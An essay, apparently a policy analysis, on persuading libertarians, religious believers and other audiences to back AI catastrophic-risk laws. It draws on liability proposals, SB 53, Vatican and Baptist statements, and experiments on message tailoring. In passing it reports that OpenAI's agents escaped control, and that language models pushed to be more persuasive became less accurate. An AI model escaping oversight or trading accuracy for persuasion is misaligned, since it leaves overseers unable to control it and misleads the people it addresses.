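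Compulsory insurance raises the limit but doesn't remove it. If insurers had to cover another $200 billion, the measure would be worth $6 billion to them and the company together, still far below its cost. Insurers also rely on holding many policies that seldom produce claims at the same time, whereas an escaped AI could do damage everywhere at once. They have no record of such catastrophes to calculate premiums from. And if a disaster would bankrupt an insurer, it has no more reason than the company to worry about losses beyond the amount that would bankrupt it.

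Nuclear power raised a similar problem. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes American reactor operators carry insurance but caps what they must pay after an accident. The government also licenses every reactor, so even here liability supplements advance approval.

In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed, as a partial solution, that courts add punitive damages when an AI causes a modest accident that could easily have been far worse. Suppose an AI does $100 million of damage but had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $50 trillion. The court could add $50 billion, which our company could pay and would want to avoid. However, judges would have to estimate odds that experts dispute, and the method only works if small accidents happen first. A company whose first serious accident was the catastrophe would never pay, so the law has to act before damage on that scale occurs.

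### Disclosure and private auditors

Disclosure rules apply earlier and don't require anyone to get permission. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, developers must report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, and the law protects employees who report dangers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as starting with transparency and gathering the evidence that later regulation would need. Customers, investors and insurers can also use the information, which should appeal to people who trust markets.

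But a company can meet a disclosure requirement with a poor plan. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that a developer could comply by publishing a statement that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. It could also abandon a promise by publishing a new policy. To satisfy opponents, California legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits, so the state has few ways to check whether companies keep their promises.

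Ball shares the worry about checking. He would turn the state disclosure laws into a federal one and have government-certified private auditors test whether each developer follows its own plan and examine how it uses AI to build more capable AI. Ball prefers private auditors because they could pay enough to hire experts, change their methods quickly and perhaps win the trust of foreign governments. Developers would have good reason to cooperate if certification protected them from some lawsuits, or if insurers and large customers insisted on it.

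He would also regulate the developer rather than each model. Companies release models often and may soon update them continuously, while better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. A rule for models above a certain size would therefore soon miss dangerous ones. He has suggested using companies' research spending to decide which ones to cover. Regulating developers would also cover AI that a company uses internally and never releases.

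One weakness of the proposal is that a developer that promised little and kept its word could earn protection from lawsuits, which would remove some of the pressure that liability provides. Ball acknowledges that auditors would at first check companies against the companies' own promises. He replies that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent standard, that the leading developers are best placed to attempt one, and that auditors would learn enough to improve it. This is a reasonable way to begin, but it gives the industry a large part in writing its own rules, which is what people fear about regulatory capture. If developers could also choose and pay their auditors, the auditors might compete by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis.

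### Limits on government use and on bailouts

A campaigner can answer the worry about state power by proposing limits on the state too. Mounk's podcast conversation *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* covers the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War over restrictions on how the government may use AI, and the problem of mass domestic surveillance. A law could let officials inspect a developer's safety work but forbid them to use the developer's models to watch citizens without a warrant.

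Such limits wouldn't stop an AI from escaping, so they can't replace safety rules. They make it easier for someone who distrusts the government to accept those rules, provided courts enforce the limits against agencies that claim a security exception.

Even some people who want few AI rules oppose bailouts. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might provide a "backstop" for the industry's borrowing, then said she had chosen the wrong word. Sacks responded that there would be no federal bailout for AI. The free-market reasoning is that investors who expect a rescue will take bigger risks, because they keep the profits and taxpayers cover the losses.

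That is a good argument about financial risk, and it extends to liability, since a cap on damages also leaves the public with losses that a company caused. But refusing bailouts would do little to prevent a catastrophe. A well-funded company with no hope of a rescue could still build an AI it couldn't control. The government might also find it hard to refuse a bailout, since Ball expects that a panic about AI investment could spread to companies building power stations and batteries.

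### How Dean Ball's views developed

Free-market conservatives may listen to Ball because of his career. According to his own *Biography*, he began writing on policy at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, has been a visiting fellow at the Heritage Foundation, and was the main staff drafter of Trump's AI Action Plan. *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published in Transformer, reported that he was also a prominent critic of SB 1047, the stricter Californian bill that preceded SB 53.

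Ball has never shared the most alarming view of superintelligence. When an interviewer for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, suggested that Ball thought a superintelligence was fairly unlikely to become an enemy of humanity, Ball explained that he considers the question mainly in terms of incentives. *What if superintelligence is just weak*, a reply to one of his essays, summarises his view as a belief that superintelligence won't be powerful enough to threaten humanity's existence. The reply objects that an AI need only be better than people to defeat them, not all-powerful. A reader commenting on the reply argues that Ball has since moved from ruling extinction out to calling it "highly unlikely" and accepting that AI presents catastrophic risks.

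Ball describes his position as more consistent than that. In June 2026 he wrote that he had spent nearly two years arguing against people who dismissed such risks, including some in the Trump administration. He recalled that a draft executive order had called them a "purely speculative suspicion", and regretted not opposing that advice more forcefully while in the White House. His position therefore fits warnings about AI-assisted bioweapons or cyberattacks better than warnings that AI will turn on humanity.

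By then Ball was also arguing that the alternative to a good law was arbitrary power. A June executive order had set up voluntary testing and, as the Hoover Institution noted, explicitly stated that it did not authorise compulsory licences. Ball thought it had led to compulsory licensing anyway. The administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model, and OpenAI was apparently limiting GPT 5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. He wrote that nobody knew what a developer had to do to get approval. He compared this to cryptocurrency, where even committed libertarians came to prefer clear rules to unpredictable enforcement. This may be the most persuasive argument for a free-market audience, because it presents the alternative to a safety law as official discretion rather than an unregulated market.

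Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported in the same month that Ball would lead a team working on OpenAI's policy and internal governance. He also has ties to Fathom, a group that promotes private verification of AI. Ball disclosed both connections in the essay and said the proposal was his own. A campaigner who quotes him to people worried about capture should mention these connections first, though they don't make his reasoning wrong.

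### How voters rated the arguments

The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* shows how ordinary Republicans and Democrats judge several of these arguments. In summer 2025 the University of Maryland group asked 1,202 American adults about a proposal to make AI pass tests before anyone could use it for important decisions about people, such as whether they get a loan or a job. Respondents read five arguments on each side and rated how convincing each was.

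| Argument | Republicans convinced | Democrats convinced |
|---|---|---|
| For: companies cut corners on safety to beat competitors | 86% | 84% |
| For: AI errors have already done widespread, irreversible harm | 86% | 84% |
| For: companies use AI to profit by harming customers | 85% | 83% |
| For: government should prevent mass harm, as it does with drugs | 83% | 86% |
| For: AI treats some groups worse than others | 77% | 79% |
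| Against: officials would build their own bias into the tests | 73% | 69% |
| Against: industry can deal with risks faster than government | 69% | 60% |
| Against: existing law already makes companies liable | 66% | 60% |
| Against: the market will punish companies that harm customers | 66% | 54% |
| Against: acting too early would slow innovation and raise prices | 65% | 57% |

Republicans found every free-market objection more convincing than Democrats did, but the two parties found the arguments for testing about equally convincing. In the end, 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats favoured the proposal. At least half of Republicans must therefore have accepted the argument about liability and supported testing anyway. The objection that both parties found most convincing was about biased officials, so campaigners have most reason to prepare an answer to it.

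Majorities called all ten arguments convincing, so people may have meant only that an argument sounded sensible. The survey had no comparison group that hadn't seen the arguments, so it can't show whether reading them changed anyone's mind. It also covered only loans and hiring, where the harm is familiar and a company could usually pay for it.

The same group's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) reports a national survey from February 2026 with questions closer to catastrophic risk. In that survey, 78% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats supported an international treaty on large-scale AI. A new federal agency to monitor AI and enforce rules is roughly what libertarians most want to avoid, yet 79% of Republicans favoured one. Republican support for testing fell six points from 2025, to 78%, while Democratic support hardly changed. In focus groups, however, conservatives have preferred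 specific measures to "more regulation", so the wording may matter even where the policy is popular.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the seven-country experiment, tested ideology more directly. Its researchers predicted that people on the left would prefer government rules to technology firms' own rules more strongly than people on the right would. They measured ideology by views on income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, subjects that divide libertarians from the left. They found "only limited support" for the prediction, and ideology didn't predict general support for regulating AI. Even people who trusted technology companies slightly preferred government rules.

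The experiment pooled people from all seven countries when it compared left and right, so American conservatives could differ from the average. It also offered only two options for who would write regulation, and a libertarian might have preferred courts, insurers or no new rules. Committed libertarians are probably too few to affect such averages much, but they have more influence in Washington than among voters. Londono points out that the president, whose administration wants light regulation, can veto any AI bill the new Congress passes.

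## Warnings in religious terms

Believers are a far larger American audience than libertarians, and some of their leaders have issued statements on AI since 2019. Most of these statements defend human dignity against things AI already does, such as replacing workers or reducing people to data. Only a few address the possibility that people could lose control of AI. The difference comes partly from which doctrines the speakers choose, because some doctrines give no reason to object to a superintelligence that reliably obeyed its owners.

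### Doctrines about people and machines

Genesis teaches that God made human beings in his image, and Jews and Christians conclude that every person has a worth that nobody can earn or lose. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI from two Vatican departments, treats intelligence as an essential aspect of this likeness to God. Even so, Catholic and Baptist teachers both deny that people will rank lower once machines can outthink them. Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* (2023) quotes the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant body in the United States, as describing human status as "divinely granted" rather than based on human capabilities.

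On this view, a superintelligence would have no right to replace people just for being more capable. This is an argument against welcoming AI as humanity's successor, but it gives no reason to expect that AI will try to replace anyone. Speakers more often apply the doctrine to daily life. For example, Pope Leo XIV warned in September 2026 that people now judge one another by efficiency, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Pope Leo at UNESCO*.

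The philosopher Meghan Sullivan appeals to human dignity to argue about who should make decisions about AI. In The Star's *To understand Pope Leo's efforts on AI, look at the man three seats away* (2026), she recalls AI developers telling her that only a few hundred people matter now, those who build the most advanced models and the politicians who can regulate them. She considers Leo's teaching a rebuttal because it means that the people of Wichita and Nairobi are not "bit players". The argument applies directly to catastrophic risks, since it implies that nobody may risk other people's lives without asking them. It goes further than the populists' argument from self-government, because a majority vote wouldn't remove the worth of the people who voted no.

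Genesis also has God place the first human in a garden to "till" and "keep" it. The command comes before the first sin, so believers often treat work as part of what people are for, which would make mass unemployment a harm even if everyone had a comfortable income. That argument is about jobs and would apply even if AI were perfectly obedient. The word "keep" supports a different argument, known as stewardship, that the earth belongs to God and people look after it on his behalf. The Quran similarly describes humanity as God's *khalifa*, or deputy, on earth. A steward may not gamble with someone else's property, so stewardship is probably the doctrine that best fits a warning about catastrophe. But it doesn't settle how much risk is too much, and a Christian doctor could cite "till" in favour of building AI that finds cures.

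An idol is something that people make and then worship. 9Colonne, an Italian news agency, summarised the Vatican's note as a warning against treating AI as a person or deifying it. Geoffrey Miller's claim that the industry is building a false god belongs to the same tradition. But the idols in the Bible are powerless, and Psalm 115 mocks them for having mouths that cannot speak, so a listener could take "false god" to mean that claims about superintelligence are empty. A campaigner who uses the phrase has to explain that people can misplace their trust in something powerful.

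The golem of Jewish legend is closer to the technical worry. It is a clay figure that a rabbi brings to life to serve him. In a version Rabbi Jacob Emden recorded in the 18th century, the golem keeps growing until its maker, afraid that it will destroy the world, removes the holy name that animates it. The legend gives listeners a familiar picture of a servant that becomes dangerous without hating anyone. But the golem's maker can still stop it, while people who warn about catastrophe fear an AI that would prevent people from shutting it down.

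### The Vatican from 2025 to 2026

*Antiqua et Nova*, which the Vatican published in January 2025 under Pope Francis, asks people to judge each application of AI by whether it promotes human dignity and the common good, and to respond "at all levels of society". It appeals to subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that the smallest body able to deal with a problem should do so. That body may be a school or a family for a classroom chatbot, but it would have to be a group of governments for an AI that could spread across the world's computers. The note comes closest to warning of catastrophe when it discusses weapons, where it repeats some researchers' concern that machines able to kill on their own could lead to machines that threaten humanity's survival.

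Pope Leo XIV made AI a priority within days of his election in May 2025. A year later he presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of teaching) on AI. According to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed* (2026), he said at the launch that AI must be "disarmed", meaning freed from uses that make it "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". The Good Newsroom's *Pope Leo XIV on AI* (2026) quotes a later message in which he gave "the loss of human agency in critical areas" as one reason for writing the encyclical. That phrase could equally describe an algorithm that rejects loan applications or an AI that resists its makers.

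Many of Pope Leo XIV's other remarks concern harms short of catastrophe. In December 2025 he worried about AI's effect on people's "capacity for wonder and contemplation" (Inside the Vatican, *Letter #100, 2025, Friday, December 5*, 2025). In August 2026 he told Catholic legislators that algorithms were creating a new form of domination and that AI threatened the family (Gioino, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*, 2026).

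Pope Leo spoke most directly about catastrophe on September 28, 2026, when reporters on his plane asked what the United States and China should do to prevent it. Trump had called fears of AI going rogue a "hoax". ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026) reports that Leo answered that experts' concerns deserved to be taken seriously and that "we can't just sit back and pretend nothing is going to happen". He added that he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night. The Straits Times' *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (2026) reports that he also criticised technology executives who wanted no guardrails.

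On October 30 he offered AI scientists five considerations, which Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* lists:

- Nobody has determined AI's future in advance.
- Machines are tools, not persons.
- People must never delegate certain decisions.
- AI must serve the common good.
- The world needs institutions, especially international ones, that can put known ethical principles into practice.

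The first point matters for catastrophic risk because many people assume that superintelligence is inevitable. In a passage quoted in *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026), Leo says that people have a responsibility to guide AI, change it and, "when necessary, reject its applications". His point about tools is mainly about blame, since he fears that legal personhood for AI would leave victims facing "a faceless entity". It doesn't imply that tools stay under control, because OpenAI's agents were tools in Leo's sense and still escaped.

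Leo asked for "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability" (Associated Press, *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework*, 2026). Those would suit a treaty on superintelligence, but he did not ask for a ban, though the encyclical called for slower development, as ABC News reported. On December 2 he was more hopeful, urging Nobel peace laureates to help AI become "an instrument of peace" (Catholic Standard, *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates to ensure AI becomes 'an instrument of peace'*).

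### Southern Baptists and the letter to Trump

The Southern Baptists' Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission published an evangelical statement on AI in 2019, with more than 70 signers. The Southern Baptist Convention followed in 2023 with its own resolution, which welcomed AI's opportunities and called for "the utmost care and discernment" in developing and using it, but proposed no particular law. A former head of the commission explained in The Christian Post (2023) that such resolutions are not binding on Southern Baptists but are a serious indication of where the consensus lies. Later Baptist documents are mostly about everyday uses of AI. In the Brentwood Statement, from the Baptist publisher Lifeway (2026), leaders discuss AI in ministry and ask Christians to resist "efficiency and convenience at any cost".

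Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025) reproduces a letter to Trump from evangelical and other Christian leaders, dated May 21, 2025, that addresses catastrophe far more directly. The signers want America to develop AI that cures diseases, "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They ask Trump to convene an advisory council, or assign its work to an existing body, and to include people of faith and ethicists whose main motive isn't commercial.

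The request is much weaker than the warning, because an advisory council can't stop a company. The signers also insist that America must win the AI race and that "there is no alternative", then warn against winning at any cost. They don't explain what the president should do if a rival seems about to build the uncontrollable machine first.

Little of the letter's argument about danger is theological. The signers never mention the image of God, and they rely on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and AI researchers. They use religious language mainly to address Trump, telling him that divine providence made him the leader who must guide AI and that God placed him for "such a time as this". The phrase comes from the Book of Esther, in which a queen risks her life to prevent the massacre of her people, so it suits a plea to avert a disaster. The messengers also suited Trump, since Samuel Rodriguez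 spoke at his first inauguration and Johnnie Moore had served on his evangelical board, according to TIME's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*.

### Statements across religions

The Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Vatican's bioethics academy launched with Microsoft and IBM in 2020, has the widest religious support. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed it in 2023, and Buddhist, Hindu and other leaders did so in Hiroshima in 2024. Signers commit to six principles: transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. A reliable AI would be less likely to escape control, but the principles are general enough that a company racing towards superintelligence can endorse them all.

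Other clergy have made more specific requests of Congress. In November 2025 a group of faith leaders urged it not to block state AI laws. In April 2026, 20 religious leaders wrote that the decision to take a life "must never be delegated to a machine", as Axios (2026) reported. They complained that the Pentagon's policy on human judgment is vague and that the defence secretary can change it without Congress. A law against machines deciding whom to kill would close one route to catastrophe, but it wouldn't cover an AI that escaped from a company's laboratory.

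### Religious belief and concern about AI

Religious leaders' statements are poor evidence of what their members think, and few surveys separate religion from politics. In a survey of Protestant churchgoers reported by The Baptist Paper, about six in ten were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, 28% were not, and 11% weren't sure. The question didn't cover human survival, and without a comparison group of people who don't attend church, the result can't show that religion increases worry.

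A survey that compares believers with non-believers could mislead if the two groups also differ in party. Suppose, using invented numbers, that religion has no effect, but 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans want to pause AI. If 70% of believers and 30% of non-believers are Republicans, and the rest are Democrats, then 46% of believers and 54% of non-believers will want a pause. The eight-point gap comes entirely from party. Differences in age and education can also create false gaps or hide real ones. A fair test would compare believers and non-believers of the same party, age and education.

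Being secular may not determine much about how a person views AI, since the two secular, liberal profiles in *Conditional Values* differed noticeably on it. Pew Research Center has found that highly religious Americans are more likely than others to see brain implants and gene editing as meddling with nature, so religion may matter more when a technology seems to change what a human being is.

Random assignment lets experiments avoid confounding by party. In a 2023 paper, Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright reported that people reminded of God became more willing to accept recommendations from AI, apparently because they felt smaller and thought more about human fallibility. The recommendations concerned matters such as food and investments, so the findings are weak evidence of how people would respond to warnings about catastrophe. But a preacher who dwells on human weakness might make a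 congregation more willing to trust AI, unless the sermon also explains that fallible people built it.

It is even less clear how Catholics, evangelicals, Jews and Muslims differ from one another. A pope can teach with an authority that no Baptist resolution has, yet Catholics still disagree. Shiner (2026), in *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization*, quotes the head of a leading Catholic AI company as saying that AI could be "one of the greatest vehicles for evangelization in history". One poll compared a quotation from Pope Leo with quotations from politicians and investors, but that tests the speaker as well as the message.

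### Providence and the end times

Belief in providence, God's direction of history, can make human extinction seem impossible. The 2019 evangelical statement says its signers do not fear the future, because nothing people create can thwart God's plan or supplant humanity. But trust in God needn't remove concern. Russell Moore, who then led the commission that released the statement, said in a news release quoted by Christianity Today (2019) that no issues kept him awake at night like technology and AI.

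Christians also have a reply from their own faith. In the Gospel of Matthew, the devil invites Jesus to jump from the temple because angels will catch him, and Jesus refuses to put God to the test. Building a machine that nobody can control and trusting God to intervene looks much like that jump. This reply lets a campaigner accept the listener's belief in providence and still ask for caution. It also allows for disasters short of extinction, which believers know God has allowed before.

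Beliefs about the end times may raise concern about AI without increasing support for a law. The Book of Revelation describes an image that speaks and demands worship, which is easy to connect with AI. But someone who thinks AI fulfils a prophecy may see no point in trying to stop it. Many evangelicals also expect the Antichrist to rule through a world government. The investor Peter Thiel argued in lectures in 2025 that the Antichrist could gain power by promising safety from dangers like AI. A listener who agrees could think Leo's "effective international institutions" would be worse than the dangers of AI.

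A campaigner can answer that a treaty with inspections leaves governments sovereign, as nuclear arms treaties did. They can also point out that Jesus taught that nobody knows when the end of the world will come, which gives Christians a reason not to plan around it. These answers won't satisfy people who distrust any international inspection, and asking them to support a domestic law may work better.

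### Secular campaigners and religious language

The Future of Life Institute hosted the evangelical letter on its website and organised the October meeting with the Vatican's academy. The institute's chairman, physicist Max Tegmark, then praised the Vatican's "strong moral leadership" in Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI*. Opponents could therefore present the religious warnings as a secular campaign disguised as a religious one.

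The record doesn't support this suspicion for the Vatican or the Baptists. Church leaders had been meeting Silicon Valley executives for nearly a decade, according to USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI amid increased reliance* (2026). The Baptist statement predates most public campaigning about catastrophic AI risk. The suspicion is harder to dismiss for the letter to Trump, because its central demand closely matches the institute's. Clergy can still sincerely agree with a group that helps them publish, but the group should disclose its part.

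Some believers object even when the campaigner is sincere. They regard the image of God as a truth about every person, and think a campaign that uses it only to win votes on AI treats it as a slogan. The objection is fair when campaigners quote selectively. Pope Leo's teaching on dignity also covers migrants and war, and he has criticised Trump over both. A campaigner who cites him only on superintelligence is likely to face questions about the rest of his teaching.

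The best reply is to distinguish quoting a doctrine from professing it. An atheist campaigner can honestly tell a Catholic audience what Leo said about AI and why it seems to support a treaty, but shouldn't claim to fear God's judgment. The campaigner can also supply the technical facts and leave the theology to believers. Leo described his own role similarly at the encyclical's launch, saying that the Church did "not possess technical answers" but had wisdom about human beings to offer.

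## Whether matched messages beat one message for everyone

A campaign that writes one warning for Baptists, another for libertarians and a third for trade unionists has to research, test and deliver all three. The extra work is worthwhile only if the three together persuade more people than the best of them would if sent to everyone. Few studies of tailoring make that comparison. An experiment can show that conservatives respond better to one argument than to another without showing whether a single argument would have worked just as well for everyone.

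The gain from tailoring is the average treatment effect when each group gets the message that moves it most, minus the average treatment effect of the best single message:

Gain = Σₖ wₖ × maxₘ T(m, k) − maxₘ Σₖ wₖ × T(m, k)

Here wₖ is group k's share of the audience, T(m, k) is the treatment effect of message m on group k, and maxₘ means choosing the message that gives the highest value. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and each message raises support for a law by the following number of points out of 100 (the numbers are invented):

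| | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 for everyone | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Message 2 for everyone | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Message 1 for A, message 2 for B | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |

Tailoring yields 3.5 points and message 1 alone yields 3, so the gain is 0.5 points. All of the gain comes from group B, because group A gets message 1 either way.

A group is more persuadable if messages have larger treatment effects on it. Persuadability helps a campaigner decide where to spend money, but a second message is worth writing only if different messages work best for different groups. If message 2 moved group A by 3 points and group B by 1, group A would be more persuadable with either message. Message 1 would still work better for both groups, so tailoring would gain nothing over sending message 1 to everyone.

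The formula also applies only if the campaigner knows which group each person belongs to. If a quarter of the people in the example received the message meant for the other group, the average would fall to 3 points (three quarters of 3.5 plus one quarter of 1.5) and the gain would disappear. A campaigner who guesses people's views on AI from their party could easily make that many mistakes.

Matching messages to groups can gain little even when a study finds a clear difference between the groups. In Castelo and Ward's experiment on medical AI, the fairness argument worked much better than the purity argument on liberals and not clearly worse on conservatives, so a campaign could have used the fairness argument for everyone and lost little.

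### How similarly groups respond

In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2021), the political scientist Alexander Coppock argues that when people with different politics receive the same information, they usually change their minds in the same direction and by similar amounts. He draws on many randomised experiments, some his own and others that he repeated or reanalysed. In one, he and two colleagues showed people a newspaper op-ed in which Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, called for a flat income tax, then compared their support for the tax, on a seven-point scale, with that of people who had read nothing.

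Among 860 people recruited online, the op-ed raised support by 1.13 points for Republicans and 0.54 for Democrats. Among 518 policy professionals, the increases were 0.52 and 0.29. Coppock regards the differences as mild, since both parties moved towards Paul's position. However, Republicans were more persuadable on this subject. The effect on them was about twice as large in both samples, and the difference in the online sample is hard to attribute to chance. The experiment used only one op-ed, so it can't show whether a different argument would have suited Democrats better.

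Coppock's evidence therefore makes large gains from tailoring less likely without ruling them out. In the invented example, both messages move both groups in the same direction, yet tailoring still helps slightly. His evidence is stronger against the fear that an argument written for one side will move the other side away from its conclusion. He says Kahan's theory predicts such a backlash, but none of his experiments found one. He also notes that people tend to dislike messages they disagree with, and that researchers can mistake this dislike for a failure to persuade.

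He excludes party cues from the claim. Learning that Republicans in Congress support a bill usually raises support among Republicans and lowers it among Democrats, so matching the messenger to the audience may gain more support than matching the wording. It also loses more support when the other party hears the message.

In these experiments, an op-ed or video typically moves opinion by about five percentage points, and between a third and a half of that effect remains after ten days. Tailoring can add only a fraction of the initial effect, so a campaigner may gain more by repeating a decent message than by perfecting several versions.

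### Experiments with targeted ads

The result most favourable to tailoring comes from a two-stage experiment that Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues ran in 2022. MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes the method. In the first stage, more than 23,000 people either watched one of many video ads or received only basic information about the policy. Some ads promoted an immigration bill and others a universal basic income. The researchers used the results to train a computer model to predict which ad would work best on which kind of person.

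In the second stage, the researchers randomly assigned more than 5,000 new people to see the ad that had done best overall, an ad chosen at random, an ad the model chose for them, or no ad. The model used between one and four facts about each person. This is almost exactly the comparison in the formula, and the targeted ads did better. Ads matched to a single trait, such as party, could be 70% more effective than the best ad for everyone. Matching on further traits, such as age and moral values, did not make the ads any more effective.

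If the best single ad raised support by 3 points, a 70% improvement would bring the effect to about 5. But the benefit varied considerably between the two policies and was even smaller in a second experiment on a less common kind of campaign, so 70% is closer to a ceiling than to a typical result. The researchers also had data from thousands of people on which ads worked on whom, while a campaigner who writes a "conservative version" by intuition has to guess.

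Established political campaigns can afford to test their ads. In *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments that 51 American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020, which tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 respondents. A small group warning about AI could use the same method, but it would have to test fewer messages on fewer people.

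Matching messages to segments without such data can go wrong. *The effectiveness of value-based messages to engage gun owners on firearm policies* tested messages about universal background checks, written to suit the values of different groups of gun owners. None changed support for background checks. One, aimed at people who own guns more or less by chance, was associated with higher support for keeping guns from domestic abusers and other dangerous people, but also with less willingness to help prevent gun violence. This matters to AI campaigners who want people to act as well as agree, because a message can improve one outcome and worsen another.

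Matching ads to personality has worked more consistently in studies. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports a small advantage in four studies. It estimates that closer matching would lead about 2,500 more people in every 100,000 to rate an ad above the middle of a five-point scale of persuasiveness. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that the advantage remained when a pop-up warned people about the targeting. But a person can rate an ad as persuasive without changing their mind about the policy, and traits such as extraversion are only weakly related to a person's politics or religion.

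### Messages written by language models

A language model can write a new message for every reader, which removes the cost of producing many versions. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested whether this helps. They collected facts about each participant, such as age, education and party, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 write a 200-word argument to suit that person. Other participants read an argument that suited somebody unlike them, a generic argument, or none. The table gives the change in support, in percentage points, compared with people who read none:

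| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to the wrong traits | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

On average, the generic message did slightly better than the tailored one, but the difference could be due to chance. The generic message was clearly better on China and NATO. Giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader made no significant difference. Messages tailored to the wrong traits did only half as well as generic ones.

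GPT-4 may have been poor at tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest it may have misjudged what particular groups believe, or written to a stereotype that put readers off. Their participants also leaned liberal and Democratic. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed with critics that the experiment doesn't rule out personalised messages working, and said they expected other studies to find some advantage. However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* also found that customised messages weren't demonstrably more persuasive than a single generic message. Most of the messages it tested moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points.

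A much larger set of experiments found a tiny advantage. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, mostly about a political issue chosen at random from 707. Telling the model about the person beforehand, or training it on such information, added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect on average, and never more than one. By comparison, a model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points.

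Experiments with chatbot conversations may understate how much tailoring could improve a leaflet. People who talk to a chatbot tell it what bothers them, so even a model that starts with no information about them can adapt as it goes. The extra 0.43 points measures only the value of knowing about the person in advance.

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared eight persuasion strategies. Telling the models to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points. Telling them to use moral reframing worked significantly worse than the plain instruction. The models may have reframed badly, as GPT-4o did when it kept returning to fairness in the conversations about transgender rights. Still, the result fits Jansson and Strimling's finding that arguments in conservative terms had no special effect on conservatives.

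Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Campaigners warning about AI would be unwise to copy the inaccuracy, since opponents can check their claims.

### Preferred and persuasive messages about AI

None of these experiments concerned AI risk. The best-known test that did comes from the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports their survey of 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

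The researchers used maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling reasons to act on AI, for instance by signing a petition. A message scores above zero if people pick it as most compelling more often than as least compelling. Forcing a choice prevents people from calling every message convincing. In the Maryland survey on testing AI, majorities found all ten arguments convincing.

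Messages about jobs ranked first and those about children second, with weapons in the middle and existential risk last. Scores varied least among the messages about children, so a campaigner who picks one of them is less likely to pick a weak one. In the mental health theme, one message about an AI therapist lowered the theme's overall score. Each theme had only three messages, so the ranking partly depends on how well the researchers wrote each one.

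Some groups had different preferences. Weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, while people aged 25 to 34 were the most responsive to inequality. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups but came fourth among people aged 18 to 24, so the researchers' abstract overstates the result when it ranks existential risk last in all demographics. Jobs and children appealed broadly, which favours using one message for everyone. But the test didn't measure treatment effects, so even a clear difference in preferences wouldn't show that tailored messages work better.

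The study had no control group that saw no messages, and it didn't measure opinions before and after people saw them. Forced choices also produce only relative scores, so some theme has to come last even if all six are persuasive. Suppose a jobs message raised support for AI rules by a hypothetical 6 points and an extinction message raised it by 5. Most people might pick jobs every time, which would make the extinction message look like a failure.

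Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, which people do poorly. The researchers' own focus groups give reason to doubt the winning theme, because participants cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The test asked which message would make people act on AI, but not what they would want done.

The sponsors also had an interest in the result, because it supports the strategy they recommend. The ranking may still be right, but others should repeat the test with messages written by people who favour warning about extinction directly.

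A survey by the Institute for Family Studies compared real statements by public figures. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, most of them in six states with important elections or strong AI laws. They showed respondents five quotations in random order, without names:

| Speaker (not shown) | Main point | Agreed |
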